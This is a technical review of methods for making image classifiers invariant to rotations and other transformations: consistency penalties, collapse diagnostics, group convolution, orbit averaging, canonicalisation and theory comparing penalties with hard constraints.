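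That task did not involve invariance. Hounie and colleagues come closer, using an adaptive weight to keep the loss on transformed images below a tolerance ε, but they don't limit the change in output. With a wide set of transformations, their larger network reached 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 84.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.5% and 84.3% for a standard method of random augmentation. On SVHN it did 0.1 points worse than that method. They still had to choose ε by cross-validation, so using a tolerance didn't save them any tuning, although a wide range of values beat training without augmentation.

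In their experiments, the final value of λ fell to almost zero once ε exceeded about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, which means that the limit had stopped affecting training. Ramirez and colleagues point out that if λ never stops growing, it often means that the network cannot meet the tolerance.

Under this rule, R and λ can oscillate, and damping the updates adds more settings. A single λ controls only the average of R, so the network's output for a few images can change by far more than ε. If the search for the largest change is weak, it underestimates R, and λ stops rising too early. As with any penalty, a network that meets the tolerance on its training images may exceed it on new ones.

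### Collapse

Wang and colleagues warn that a large weight pushes training towards collapse, where the network gives every image the same output and so has zero penalty.

Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, the full version of the work on DAIR, use the constant network to bound the penalty. With K equally common labels and all weights at zero, every label gets a probability of 1/K, so the ordinary loss is ln K and the penalty is zero. The best network cannot have a higher total than this, so λR ≤ ln K, and therefore

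R ≤ ln K / λ

With 10 labels and λ = 100, R is at most 0.023. The same argument applies to the worst-case penalty, so very large weights are probably unnecessary. The best weights in the full version were all between 0.2 and 100.

The bound doesn't mean that a large λ must cause collapse. An accurate invariant network, if one exists, also has zero penalty and has a much lower ordinary loss, so it is the better solution at every λ. Collapse is then a failure of the optimisation: early in training, before the network has learned anything useful, making all outputs alike is the quickest way to reduce the total. (If the set contains label changes, as with the 6 and the 9, the objective itself favours uncertain answers.)

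On rotated digits, Huang and colleagues found that networks trained with several of the penalties collapsed to 10% accuracy, which is chance, when the weight was large. Changing the learning rate didn't help. Networks trained with the KL or square-root penalty avoided this collapse, though their accuracy also declined beyond some weight. The square roots help because they make the penalty weak while the losses are high. Losses of 3 and 4 give a penalty of 0.07, while losses of 0 and 1 give a penalty of 1. The pressure towards consistency therefore grows as the network learns. Starting λ near zero and raising it gradually should have a similar effect with other penalties.

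Collapse is easy to recognise from measurements other than the penalty, which falls almost to zero and so looks like success. The ordinary loss stays near ln K (2.30 for 10 labels, 4.61 for 100), accuracy stays near 1/K, natural and worst-case accuracy are equal, and the scores are nearly the same for photographs of different objects.

A milder version of this problem is harder to spot. Huang and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about photographs and to give the same answer when an irrelevant object was removed. With a large λ, 98% of its correct answers stayed the same after the edit, but overall accuracy dropped by six or seven points. A network can also become insensitive to changes that matter while its ordinary test accuracy stays high.

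### A nearest-neighbour test of invariance

Wang and colleagues' invariance score, the share of a picture's nearest neighbours that come from the same original image, can also help diagnose a trained network. With t transformations, one of which leaves the image unchanged, the score uses each picture's t nearest neighbours, measured by the sum of absolute differences between outputs. The shares are averaged over the pictures with each label, then over the labels.

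If each handwritten 3 appears in five rotations, and three of a picture's five nearest neighbours are versions of the same 3 as the picture, it scores 0.6. The picture counts as its own neighbour, so the score is normally at least 1/t.

A network can have a high worst-case accuracy and a low score, because its outputs can vary a good deal without changing the predicted class. On MNIST digits with altered contrast, the network trained with a discriminator had a worst-case accuracy of 97.7% and a score of 20.0%, barely above the minimum of 17% for six transformations. On rotated CIFAR-10 images, a network trained without augmentation had a worst-case accuracy of 15.3% and a score of 47.3%. Training with the ℓ1 penalty raised the accuracy to 50.7% but lowered the score to 40.7%.

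The score helps detect collapse. If all outputs are nearly identical, a picture's nearest neighbours are largely arbitrary, so the score is low even though the penalty is close to zero. The run that probably collapsed under the KL penalty on MNIST texture fits this pattern. Scores in that setting averaged 76% with a spread of 34 points, which is what two runs near 100% and one near 28% would give.

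Good classifiers can also score low, so a low score is a warning only when accuracy is low too. A more direct test of whether the output stays constant is to measure the largest change on held-out images, using a stronger search than in training.

### What an average penalty adds to augmentation

There is a theoretical reason to expect an average penalty (k = 1 in the training step) to beat augmentation alone. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022) analyses linear regression with d input dimensions, N examples and label noise of variance σ², where the transformations change the input along d_aug directions. The expected excess error is

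(d − d_aug) σ² / N with the penalty

(d − d_aug + d′) σ² / N with augmentation alone

where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the augmentation. The penalty removes the irrelevant directions from the problem, while augmentation may leave the model to learn from noisy labels that some of them don't matter. With d = 100, d_aug = 30, N = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the error is 0.07 with the penalty and up to 0.10 without it.

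Botev and colleagues tested an average penalty on full ImageNet. They put several randomly transformed copies of each image in the same batch and penalised the KL divergence, in both directions, between the outputs for every pair of copies. The batch size stayed the same, so with 8 copies of each image, a batch of 1,024 held 128 different images. The table gives natural accuracy in per cent.

| Data and network | One copy | 8 or 16 copies | 8 or 16 copies with penalty |
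|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 74.1 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet, NF-ResNet-101 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet, NFNet-F0 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 81.9 |

The penalty accounts for between a third and a half of the total gain, and using more copies accounts for the rest. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over five runs, but each ImageNet figure comes from a single run.

They also trained networks on the average of the logits over all copies, which makes the averaged prediction insensitive to the choice of copy. Without a penalty, these networks reached only 71.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.8% for averaging the losses, even when both methods averaged over 16 copies of each test image. Averaging the logits constrains the individual outputs very little. If "dog" leads "cat" by 8 on one copy of a dog image and trails by 2 on another, the average lead is 3, but the network still misclassifies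 the second copy. Adding the penalty closed the gap in the single-image tests.

The penalty helps less when the random copies already cover the test conditions. In the rotation experiments with DAIR, it raised test accuracy from 71.1% to 84.1% when the copies left out the test angles, but only from 95.8% to 96.0% when they covered every angle.

DAIR also works when a transformation changes the correct output in a known way. Huang and colleagues scrambled place names in conversations with a booking assistant, so the assistant's record of the request should contain the scrambled name. On conversations with unfamiliar names, the record was entirely right in 53.1% of turns with augmentation alone and 56.1% with DAIR. It was entirely right in only 40.5% with a KL penalty, which pushes the outputs to be the same even though they should differ here. DAIR shares a drawback with the rise-in-loss penalty,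 which is that equal losses don't guarantee equal outputs.

Natural accuracy understates the benefit of penalising even the average change. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adding a KL penalty to random augmentation lowered natural accuracy from 89.9% to 89.3% but raised worst-case accuracy from 58.3% to 73.5%, two points higher than adversarial training with ten draws per image and no penalty. On SVHN, where house numbers naturally lean, the same penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 82.6% to 90.7% and natural accuracy from 94.0% to 96.2%.

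## Building the invariance into the model

A penalty doesn't guarantee invariance on new photographs, but a designer can guarantee it by building it into the model. The designer can share weights across rotated copies of each filter, average the output over all rotated versions of the image (its orbit), or turn every image to a standard pose before the network processes it.

### Sharing weights across rotated filters

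A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image and records how strongly each patch matches it. These values form a new grid, called a feature map. Because the layer applies the same filter at every position, shifting the image shifts the map. Rotating the image, however, does not generally just rotate the map. A filter that detects vertical edges will respond to the sides of an upright tower, but not after a quarter turn makes those sides horizontal. *HexaConv* (2018) shows that convolving a rotated image with a filter is the same as convolving the original image with the filter turned the opposite way, and then rotating the result. An ordinary layer may not contain that turned filter.

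Group convolution, from Cohen and Welling's *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016), supplies it. For the four quarter turns it works like this:

1. The first layer applies each filter in all four orientations, which gives four feature maps per filter instead of one.
2. When the image makes a quarter turn, each map turns with it and moves to the next place in its group of four. The response to the tower's sides is now in the map for horizontal edges.
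3. Each filter in a later layer reads all four maps of every group, and the layer again applies it in four orientations. Rotating such a filter means turning each of its four slices and moving each slice to the next place.
4. Operations that act on each number separately, such as setting negative values to zero, preserve this pattern, so any number of layers can follow one another.
5. The last step takes the maximum or the average over the four orientations and over all positions. The order of the maps no longer matters, so the output is invariant.

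*Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies this design to microscope slides, which have no natural orientation. To outline a region, its network pools over orientations but keeps positions, so the outline turns with the slide.

Pooling earlier is simpler but works less well. When Cohen and Welling took the maximum over orientations after every layer, the network did significantly worse than one that pooled only at the end, probably because early pooling discards information about how the parts of an object are rotated relative to one another.

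The guarantee holds for any weights and any square image, but only for the four quarter turns. The drawback is mostly extra computation. As *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) explains, a filter that takes input from four orientations has four times as many weights as an ordinary one. Cohen and Welling therefore halved the number of filters, which keeps the number of weights about the same. The table gives the figures for a middle layer with 3 × 3 filters and equal numbers of input and output channels.

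| Layer | Weights | Feature maps | Multiplications per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 64 channels | 36,864 | 64 | 36,864 |
| Four rotations, 64 channels | 147,456 | 256 | 589,824 |
| Four rotations, 32 channels | 36,864 | 128 | 147,456 |

With the same number of weights, the layer needs twice the memory for its maps and four times the computation.

Even for quarter turns, careless design can break the guarantee. Many networks have layers that shrink their feature maps by keeping every second pixel. In a row of eight pixels, such a layer keeps pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7. After a half turn, those positions hold the original pixels 8, 6, 4 and 2, so the layer passes on different information. In a row of nine, it keeps the same five pixels before and after the turn.

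A bigger gap is that the built-in invariance doesn't cover angles between quarter turns. Every angle is within 45 degrees of a quarter turn, so the network still has to learn to handle tilts of up to 45 degrees from its training images. Using 16 rotations reduces the largest tilt to about 11 degrees, but the rotated filters no longer fit the pixel grid exactly, and the amount of computation rises steeply. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022) timed two such networks on rotated digits in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*. One pass through the training data took 4.5 seconds with 4 rotations and 42 seconds with 16, although the two networks had almost the same number of weights.

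### Averaging over the orbit

The average over four quarter-turn copies, introduced at the start as the simplest hard constraint, extends to any finite group G with |G| members:

F(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(g·x), with g running over G

For a continuous group, such as rotations by every angle, an integral replaces the sum. Rotating each output back before averaging makes the result equivariant instead of invariant. Gandikota and colleagues point out that group convolution does this inside every layer, with a convolution in place of f.

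A network is invariant exactly when its output depends only on the input's orbit as a whole. Taking either the maximum or the mean over the transformed copies therefore makes the network invariant, and so does pooling the copies' internal features before the final layer.

The method works with any existing network and needs no new kind of layer, but each prediction takes |G| forward passes. Pooling over four copies takes more memory in training, and in one experiment Gandikota and colleagues had to cut the batch from 128 images to 32 to fit it in their graphics processor's memory.

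No program can average over infinitely many angles. Averaging over 360 rotations, one degree apart, omits the angles in between, such as half a degree, and because each rotation interpolates between pixels, the copies of a tilted photograph do not quite match those of the upright one. Some of the copies may also look nothing like the training data, as Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*. If a network was trained only on upright cars, three of the four outputs in the quarter-turn average come from cars lying on their sides or roofs, so the average, though perfectly invariant, may give the same wrong answer in all four orientations.

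### Turning every image to a standard pose

Canonicalisation picks one member of the orbit by a fixed rule and gives only that member to the network. If the rule picks the same member whichever version of the image it starts from, the whole system is invariant, and it needs only one forward pass.

Gandikota and colleagues base their rule on the brightness gradient, an arrow at each point of the image that points towards where the image gets brighter fastest. They call the rule an orbit mapping, and it has four steps:

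1. Blur the image slightly to remove noise, and fill in the space between pixels by bilinear interpolation.
2. Compute the gradient at many points on two circles around the centre, with radii of 0.05 and 0.4 times the image's width.
3. Average these gradients into a single arrow.
4. Rotate the image until the arrow points straight up.

Suppose the average arrow of a dog photograph points 50 degrees clockwise from vertical. The program turns the photograph 50 degrees anticlockwise. If the photograph were tilted another 20 degrees clockwise, the arrow would point to 70 degrees and the program would turn the photograph back by 70, so the network would receive the same image. The points lie on circles because a circle rotated about its centre covers the same points.

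The orbit mapping adds little training time. On CIFAR-10, a pass through the training images took 18.6 seconds with it and 18.1 seconds without it, while adversarial training on the worst of ten rotations took 72 seconds.

The proof treats an image as a continuous function, so it holds only approximately for images made of pixels. Blur from interpolation changes the gradients, so two tilted copies of the same photograph can end up at slightly different angles. The error becomes large when the average arrow is short. Around a dark ball on a white background, for example, the gradients point outwards in every direction and cancel, so the remaining arrow is mostly noise and a small change to the pixels can reverse its direction. *Training or Architecture?* (2021), an earlier version of the work, notes that when the arrow has zero length, a second rule has to choose the pose.

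To measure how often this happens, Gandikota and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images in steps of one degree and recorded the angle of each copy in its "standard" pose. The standard deviation of these angles was below 4 degrees for 44% of the images, below 10 degrees for 78%, and 10 degrees or more for the remaining 22%.

The rule also does not depend on what the picture shows. Two cars with different brightness patterns may end up at different angles, so the network still has to recognise cars in many orientations. Canonicalisation makes the network give the same answer for every rotated copy of a photograph, but that answer can still be wrong. Gandikota and colleagues found that adding random rotations in training helped further.

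The guarantee does hold in practice for data without a pixel grid. Gandikota and colleagues also worked with 3D point clouds, which describe an object by a list of coordinates. They moved the centre of each cloud to the origin, lined up its main axes with the coordinate axes and used a set rule to fix the signs of those axes. Average and worst-case accuracy on rotated clouds were then the same.

A network can also learn the standard pose by scoring each possible rotation of an image and choosing the best. This usually assumes that the training images already share a pose. Schmidt and Stober (2025), in *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment*, argue that real collections never do, which makes the learned rule brittle. They re-align the 1% of training images with the highest loss every five passes through the data. They use an equivariant network to score the rotations,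 since an ordinary one could learn to report the same pose for every image. The symmetry is therefore still built in, but in a smaller network. An object that looks the same at several angles, such as a starfish, has no single best pose under any rule.

Other methods search for the pose that makes a pretrained classifier most confident. Kim and colleagues show that this confidence can rise and fall many times as the angle changes, so the search can get stuck, as gradient search for the worst rotation can. They instead draw the pose at random, favouring poses that resemble the training data. With perfect sampling, the probability of each answer would be the same for every version of an image, although two runs could still give different answers.

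### Why small rotations add up to every rotation

All three designs normally cover a whole group. No network can be exactly invariant to tilts of up to 30 degrees on every possible image and still respond to larger tilts, though such a network would be useful.

Let r be a rotation by 30 degrees. The condition says that f(r·x) = f(x) for every image x. The rotated image r·x is itself an image, so the condition applies to it too, and so on:

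f(x) = f(r·x) = f(r²·x) = … = f(r⁶·x)

A network that is exactly invariant to rotations of up to 30 degrees is invariant to every rotation, because small rotations add up to larger ones. Six rotations of 30 degrees make 180, so the network gives an upside-down image the same output as the upright one and cannot tell a 6 from a 9. Lowering the limit to one degree does not help, because 180 one-degree rotations also make 180 degrees.

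A tolerance loosens the chain. If each step may change the output by at most ε, and the measure of change is a true distance, then six steps may change it by up to 6ε. With ε = 0.1, the probability of "6" could fall from 0.8 for the upright digit to 0.2 for the upside-down one without any step breaking the limit. With ε = 0.01 it could fall only to 0.74, which is nearly as restrictive as exact invariance. (For the squared distance, which is not a true distance, six steps of at most ε can add up to 36ε.)

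Yang and colleagues avoid the chain because their condition applies only within separate sets of images that occur in the data. If handwritten digits lean by at most 15 degrees, one set contains a 6 at every angle from −15 to +15 degrees. The same shape turned by 165 to 195 degrees is a 9, and those images form a second set. Nobody writes the shape at 90 degrees, so the condition doesn't connect the two sets, and the model can give one output throughout the first and another throughout the second.

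A penalty can express this because it averages over training images and compares each one only with nearby versions of itself. The search reaches beyond the natural sets, however, so the gap between them has to be wide enough to keep their comparisons separate. For these digits, the comparisons for the 6 extend up to 45 degrees and those for the 9 extend down to 135, so no comparison connects the two.

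More generally, if digits lean by up to a degrees, the search range is 2a and the comparisons reach 3a. The comparisons from 6s and 9s meet at 90 degrees when a = 30. If a = 40, the search from a 6 never reaches a 9, but searches from both digits reach the sideways shape at 90 degrees. A penalty of zero would then require the model to give that shape the same output as both the 6 and the 9. Checking that no single search turns one digit into another is therefore not enough.

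An architecture performs the same calculation on every grid of pixels, realistic or not. If it were built to give the same output when a digit is rotated by up to 30 degrees, this would also hold for a digit already on its side, so repeated small rotations would make the model invariant to rotations of any size. A designer could add a first stage that estimates how far a digit leans and corrects only small leans, but that stage would have to learn what an upright digit looks like, with no guarantee that it learned this correctly.

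### What exact symmetry gains

If the correct answer is the same over the whole orbit, a built-in constraint should reduce the error on new data, because the model doesn't have to learn the symmetry from examples. Earlier theory supported this only with upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound for one model doesn't prove that its error is smaller than another's. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated the gain exactly.

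They split any model f into two parts:

f = F + f⊥

where F is the average of f over the orbit and f⊥ is what remains, which averages to zero over every orbit. For the squared error they prove that

error of f − error of F = E [ f⊥(X)² ]

Averaging therefore never increases the error, and it reduces the error unless the model was already invariant.

For example, let the correct value be 1 at all four quarter turns of an image, and let the model's outputs be 1.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The mean squared error is 0.045. The average output is 0.9, which has a squared error of 0.01. The deviations from the average are 0.3, −0.1, 0 and −0.2, and their mean square is 0.035, which equals the difference between the two errors.

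The result holds only if every version of an image is equally likely in the data. This condition suits tissue slides but not street photographs. If nearly all test images are upright, and the model gives the correct output of 1 for upright images but 0.2 for the other three orientations, averaging the four outputs gives 0.4 and makes the model worse.

For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi also work out how the gain depends on the amount of data. With d inputs drawn from a normal distribution, n training examples (n > d + 1) and label noise of variance σ², the expected gain is

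σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1)

Here dim A is the number of independent directions in the weights that averaging removes. If the answer doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, all the weights must be equal, so dim A = d − 1. If the answer only has to stay the same when the first input changes sign, that input's weight must be zero, so dim A = 1. The table uses d = 100 and σ² = 1.

| Training examples | Gain, any order of inputs | Gain, one sign flip |
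|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Building in a symmetry helps a lot when the symmetry is large and data are scarce, but it is hardly worthwhile when the symmetry is small. With fewer examples than input dimensions, the constraint helps even if the labels contain no noise. Some of this gain is available without a constraint, since an average penalty also removed the irrelevant directions from the problem in the linear analysis of consistency penalties described earlier.

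The proof compares a trained model with its average, so it applies most directly to averaging at test time. It does not predict how much better a group-convolutional network, which has the symmetry throughout training, would do than an ordinary network.

### The price of exactness

Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, asked how many transformed copies an average needs. In their setting, the group is finite and the program combines the outputs with fixed weights that sum to one:

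F(x) = Σ ω(g) · f(g⁻¹·x)

The number of nonzero weights ω(g) measures the computation required. The same weights must work for every function in a given class and for every input.

Exact invariance provably requires averaging over all |G| transformations in the group G once the class of functions is rich enough. For linear functions of 20 inputs, averaging over the 20 circular shifts of the inputs is enough to make the result independent of their order. Once the class also contains products of enough inputs, the average must include all 20! (about 2.4 quintillion) orderings.

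Approximate invariance means that the mean squared change in output, averaged over inputs and transformations, falls to at most a fraction ε of its original value. For this the cost is at most about

(8/3) · ln |G| / ε

The proof draws that many transformations at random and gives them equal weight. For a single function, n random draws reduce the mean squared change to about 1/n of its original value, regardless of the group's size. The factor ln |G| arises because one set of draws must work for every function in the class. The table uses ε = 0.1.

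| Group | Copies for exact invariance | Bound for approximate invariance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 quarter turns | 4 | 37 |
| 360 one-degree rotations | 360 | 157 |
| All orderings of 20 items | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,129 |

The theorem does not reduce the number of copies needed for quarter turns, since four copies give exact invariance. For orderings, where exact averaging is infeasible, it allows far fewer copies. A stricter version, in which the limit holds for each transformation separately, needs up to four times as many copies. For the 360 rotations, this is more than the number of rotations in the whole group.

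Both versions average over inputs, so the output for a few images may still change a lot. This guarantee is much weaker than the one from a small worst-case penalty, which measures the largest change for each image. The theorem also does not cover canonicalisation, which chooses a rotation based on the input. When the standard pose is stable, as it is for most point clouds, one copy gives exact invariance for a group of any size.

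## When the penalty and the constraint have the same solution

Under certain conditions, a penalty and a hard constraint have the same best model. Yang and colleagues prove one theorem that relates the worst-case loss to the constraint (Theorem 1) and another that gives conditions under which invariance does not reduce natural accuracy (Theorem 2). Both theorems are about the best possible model, which training may not find.

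### Why the worst-case loss leads to invariant models

Let V be the class of all functions that are invariant on every transformation set, and let F be the class of functions the network can represent. Theorem 1 assumes that F contains all of V. It then states that

- every f that minimises the worst-case loss E [ sup ℓ(f(x′), Y) ] is invariant;
- any f that minimises the ordinary loss E [ ℓ(f(X), Y) ] among the functions in V also minimises the worst-case loss.

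An ambiguous photograph might have a set of two equally common versions, upright and tilted, and be labelled "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time. A network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the upright version and 0.5 for the tilted one. If the label is "dog", the tilted version has the higher loss, −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the label is "cat", the upright version has the higher loss, −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Weighting these two losses by how often each label occurs gives a worst-case loss of 1.18. A network that gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 for both versions has a worst-case loss of 0.61.

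The proof of the first claim takes the same route for any set:

1. Suppose f minimises the worst-case loss but takes several values on one set. Call the collection of these values A.
2. For each label, the worst-case loss uses whichever value in A is worst for that label. Using one value for all labels cannot give a higher result, so E [ max ℓ(a, Y) ] ≥ max E [ ℓ(a, Y) ], with a ranging over A. In the example, the two sides are 1.18 and 0.76.
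3. Let a* be the constant output with the lowest expected loss on the set, here 0.7. At least one value in A differs from a* and has a higher expected loss. The right-hand side is therefore greater than E [ ℓ(a*, Y) ], here 0.61.
4. Replace f by a* on this set and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The new function has a lower worst-case loss than f, which contradicts step 1.

The second claim follows from the first because an invariant function has the same loss on every version of an image, so its worst-case loss equals its ordinary loss. The invariant function with the lowest ordinary loss therefore also has the lowest worst-case loss among invariant functions, and by the first claim no other function has a lower worst-case loss.

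Step 3 requires the best constant to be unique, which Yang and colleagues assume without stating. If the outputs are logits, it isn't unique, because adding 1 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A minimiser could then have different logits for the two versions, though not different probabilities. The second claim doesn't depend on uniqueness.

Step 4 needs separate sets. If the tilted photograph also belonged to another set, changing the output there would affect that set's loss too.

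Step 4 also needs the class F to contain the new function. Suppose two versions of an object have x = 1 and x = 2, the correct output is 1 for both, and the model can only compute f(x) = wx. Adversarial training, which minimises the worst-case squared error, gives w = 2/3, with outputs of 0.67 and 1.33 and an error of 1/9. The invariance constraint forces w = 0, which has an error of 1.

Finally, the averages run over every image that could occur, which assumes unlimited data. With a finite training set, the argument still holds for sets that contain a training image, but it implies nothing about the output on other sets.

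### When invariance costs no natural accuracy

Theorem 2 adds the assumption that the label depends on the image only through its transformation set:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | G(X))

If tilting a photograph does not change the probability of any label, then any minimiser of the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss.

We again prove this one set at a time. Since the label probabilities are the same throughout the set, a given output has the same expected loss on every version. If a function uses several outputs on the set, we can replace them all with the one that has the lowest expected loss, which never increases the ordinary loss. So some invariant function minimises the ordinary loss, and for invariant functions the two losses are equal.

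The converse, that every minimiser of the ordinary loss is invariant, needs two more conditions. First, the best output must again be unique, for which Yang and colleagues require the loss to be injective, meaning that different outputs give different losses. Second, every version in the set must occur in the data, because the ordinary loss does not depend on the model's outputs for versions that never appear.

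The table shows the ambiguous photograph under two assumptions about its labels. In both cases, 70% of the labels are "dog" overall.

| "Dog" probability, upright / tilted | Worst-case loss | Ordinary loss, labels 70% "dog" for both versions | Ordinary loss, labels 90% "dog" upright and 50% tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

In the last column, tilting changes the label probabilities, so Theorem 2 does not apply. The invariant network still has the lowest worst-case loss, but its ordinary loss is 0.10 higher than the other network's.

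The experiments partly agree with the theorem, since adding the KL penalty to random augmentation raised natural accuracy on SVHN but slightly lowered it on CIFAR-10. The drop shows that a penalty can slightly reduce accuracy in practice, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the data were finite and the search included versions that don't occur in them.

### Why pixel noise is different

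Earlier research had found a conflict between accuracy and robustness to pixel noise. Yang and colleagues discuss artificial examples, including one from the paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced TRADES, in which the model that best withstands noise must have a higher ordinary loss than the best ordinary model, even with unlimited data. Theorem 2 does not cover these examples because an image can belong to more than one noise set.

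An invented example shows how overlapping sets cause the conflict. Each image is a single pixel with brightness 0, 1 or 2, and the three levels are equally common. The label is "dog" if the brightness is 0 or 1 and "cat" if it is 2. Noise can change the brightness by one level.

| Image | Label | Versions that noise can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dog | 0, 1 |
| 1 | Dog | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | Cat | 1, 2 |

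An ordinary classifier can get all three right. But brightness 1 appears in every set, so a function that is constant on each set must be constant everywhere. The lowest worst-case loss comes from giving "dog" a probability of 2/3 for every image. This misclassifies the cat and lowers natural accuracy from 100% to 67%.

Rotations avoid the conflict only if their sets are separate. They can cause it if, for example, the search ranges around a 6 and a 9 meet.

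### A model with two features

Theorem 1 concerns a penalty of exactly zero, which a finite λ usually doesn't produce. The simplest case is a model with two input features,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the correct answer stays the same when the two features swap places. A hard constraint would set w₁ = w₂. Without one, noise in the labels might lead to weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which differ by D = 0.4.

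The penalty is λ E [ (f(x) − f(swapped x))² ]. Each set contains only x and its swapped version, so this is also the worst-case penalty. Swapping changes the output by (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂), and the mean square of x₁ − x₂ is 2. With d = w₁ − w₂, the penalty is therefore 2λd². Moving the difference from D to d while keeping the sum of the weights fixed adds ½(d − D)² to the squared error. Training therefore minimises

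½(d − D)² + 2λd²

The derivative, d − D + 4λd, is zero at

d = D / (1 + 4λ)

| λ | Difference d | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.700 and 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.540 and 0.460 |
| 10 | 0.0098 | 0.505 and 0.495 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.5005 and 0.4995 |
| Hard constraint | 0 | 0.500 and 0.500 |

The difference reaches zero only as λ goes to infinity, because a squared penalty is almost flat near zero. At λ = 10, reducing d from 0.01 to 0 would lower the penalty by 0.002 but raise the squared error by 0.004. A penalty on the absolute change is not flat near zero, so if the features are normally distributed, it would make the weights exactly equal from about λ = 0.35. However, its kink at zero makes gradient training harder. A small remaining difference hardly matters on data like the training data, but it can matter more when the data shift.

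In a neural network, a larger λ may not help as much as the formula suggests. *Path-Aligned Constraint Equivariance* (2026) tested penalties on other kinds of constraints, such as requiring a predicted flow to have no sources or sinks. Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 still left a violation more than ten times as large as the built-in methods did. On a simpler constraint, that the outputs sum to one, the penalty did almost as well as the built-in methods. These constraints are not symmetries, but the results suggest that a penalty enforces some constraints more closely than others.

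### Deep linear networks

Duan and Montúfar extend the comparison to deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step. The product of these matrices is a single matrix W. If the network's narrowest layer has r units, W has rank at most r, so the output depends on at most r independent combinations of the inputs. This rank limit makes the problem non-convex, because the average of two matrices of rank r can have a higher rank.

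They study groups in which repeating one transformation g produces all the others, such as quarter turns. With G = I − g, the network is invariant exactly when WG = 0, and the penalised loss is

(1/n) ‖WX − Y‖² + λ ‖WG‖²

where the columns of X and Y are the n training inputs and their targets. For the two swapped features, the formula for the best W gives the same factor, 1 + 4λ.

The main results compare the penalised loss with a hard constraint and with augmentation that uses every transformation in the group. The constraint and augmentation have the same global optimum if the transformations preserve lengths, as quarter turns do. As λ grows, the optimum of the penalised problem moves continuously towards that solution.

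The penalty can also have more critical points, where the gradient is zero. Let d be the number of independent invariant directions in the input, and m the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. The constraint and augmentation each have "d choose r" critical points, and the penalty has "m choose r". With d = 4, m = 6 and r = 2, these counts are 6 and 15. If d is larger than m, the number of outputs limits both counts and they should be equal. In all three problems, every critical point except the global optimum is a saddle, where the loss still decreases in some direction, so the extra points can slow training but are not false minima.

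Duan and Montúfar tested this on 1,000 small MNIST digits, excluding 9s, rotated by quarter turns. All three methods converged after roughly 500 passes through the data, and the penalty was about as accurate as the other two with a suitable λ. The part of W that breaks the symmetry grew and then shrank towards zero under augmentation, but it stayed above zero under the penalty, as in the two-feature model.

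These results rely on squared error and linear layers. Duan and Montúfar warn that the three optima generally differ with other losses or more complicated models.

### Nonlinear networks

With nonlinear layers, even a model that begins exactly symmetric may not stay so. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) compares augmentation with a hard constraint in such networks. Under mild conditions on the architecture, and with augmentation over the whole group, both methods have the same stationary points within E, the set of weights that make every layer equivariant. But a point that is stable under the constraint can be unstable under augmentation, because a small change that moves the weights out of E can grow during training. The constraint prevents this by keeping the weights in E.

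Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, add a penalty to keep the weights near E:

(γ/2) · (distance of the weights from E)²

For any limit on how far the weights start from E, a large enough γ provably makes them converge to E exponentially fast. The proof assumes augmentation over the whole group and a loss whose curvature does not change too abruptly.

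A simplified equation shows why a finite weight is enough here but was not in the two-feature model. Let u be the distance from E, and suppose that it changes during training at the rate

b − (σ + γ)u

Here σ is the curvature of the loss across the ridge, and b is the pull of the data away from E. Without augmentation, b is generally not zero, so u settles at b/(σ + γ), just as the difference between the weights settled at D/(1 + 4λ). Full augmentation makes b zero. If σ is then −3, the distance grows without a penalty but shrinks to zero with γ = 5. In the two-feature model, the curvature is positive, so training on swapped copies alone makes the weights equal.

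Nordenfors and Flinth tested four values of γ on MNIST, using a small convolutional network and quarter turns. They started the weights near E, repeated each test 30 times, and measured the weights' distance from E but not the network's accuracy. At γ = 100, the weights stayed close to E with or without augmentation. At γ = 1, they stayed close only with augmentation, and at γ = 0.0001 they drifted away in both cases.

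This penalty applies to the weights, so it requires the same knowledge of the group as a built-in design and cannot handle a limited range of rotations such as 30 degrees. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) uses a similar idea, with separate penalties on the symmetric and non-symmetric parts of the model. In a test on points in a plane, rotation barely changed the boundary between the two classes when the penalty on the non-symmetric part was much larger. When the two penalties were about equal, they had the same effect as shrinking all the weights, with no preference for symmetry.

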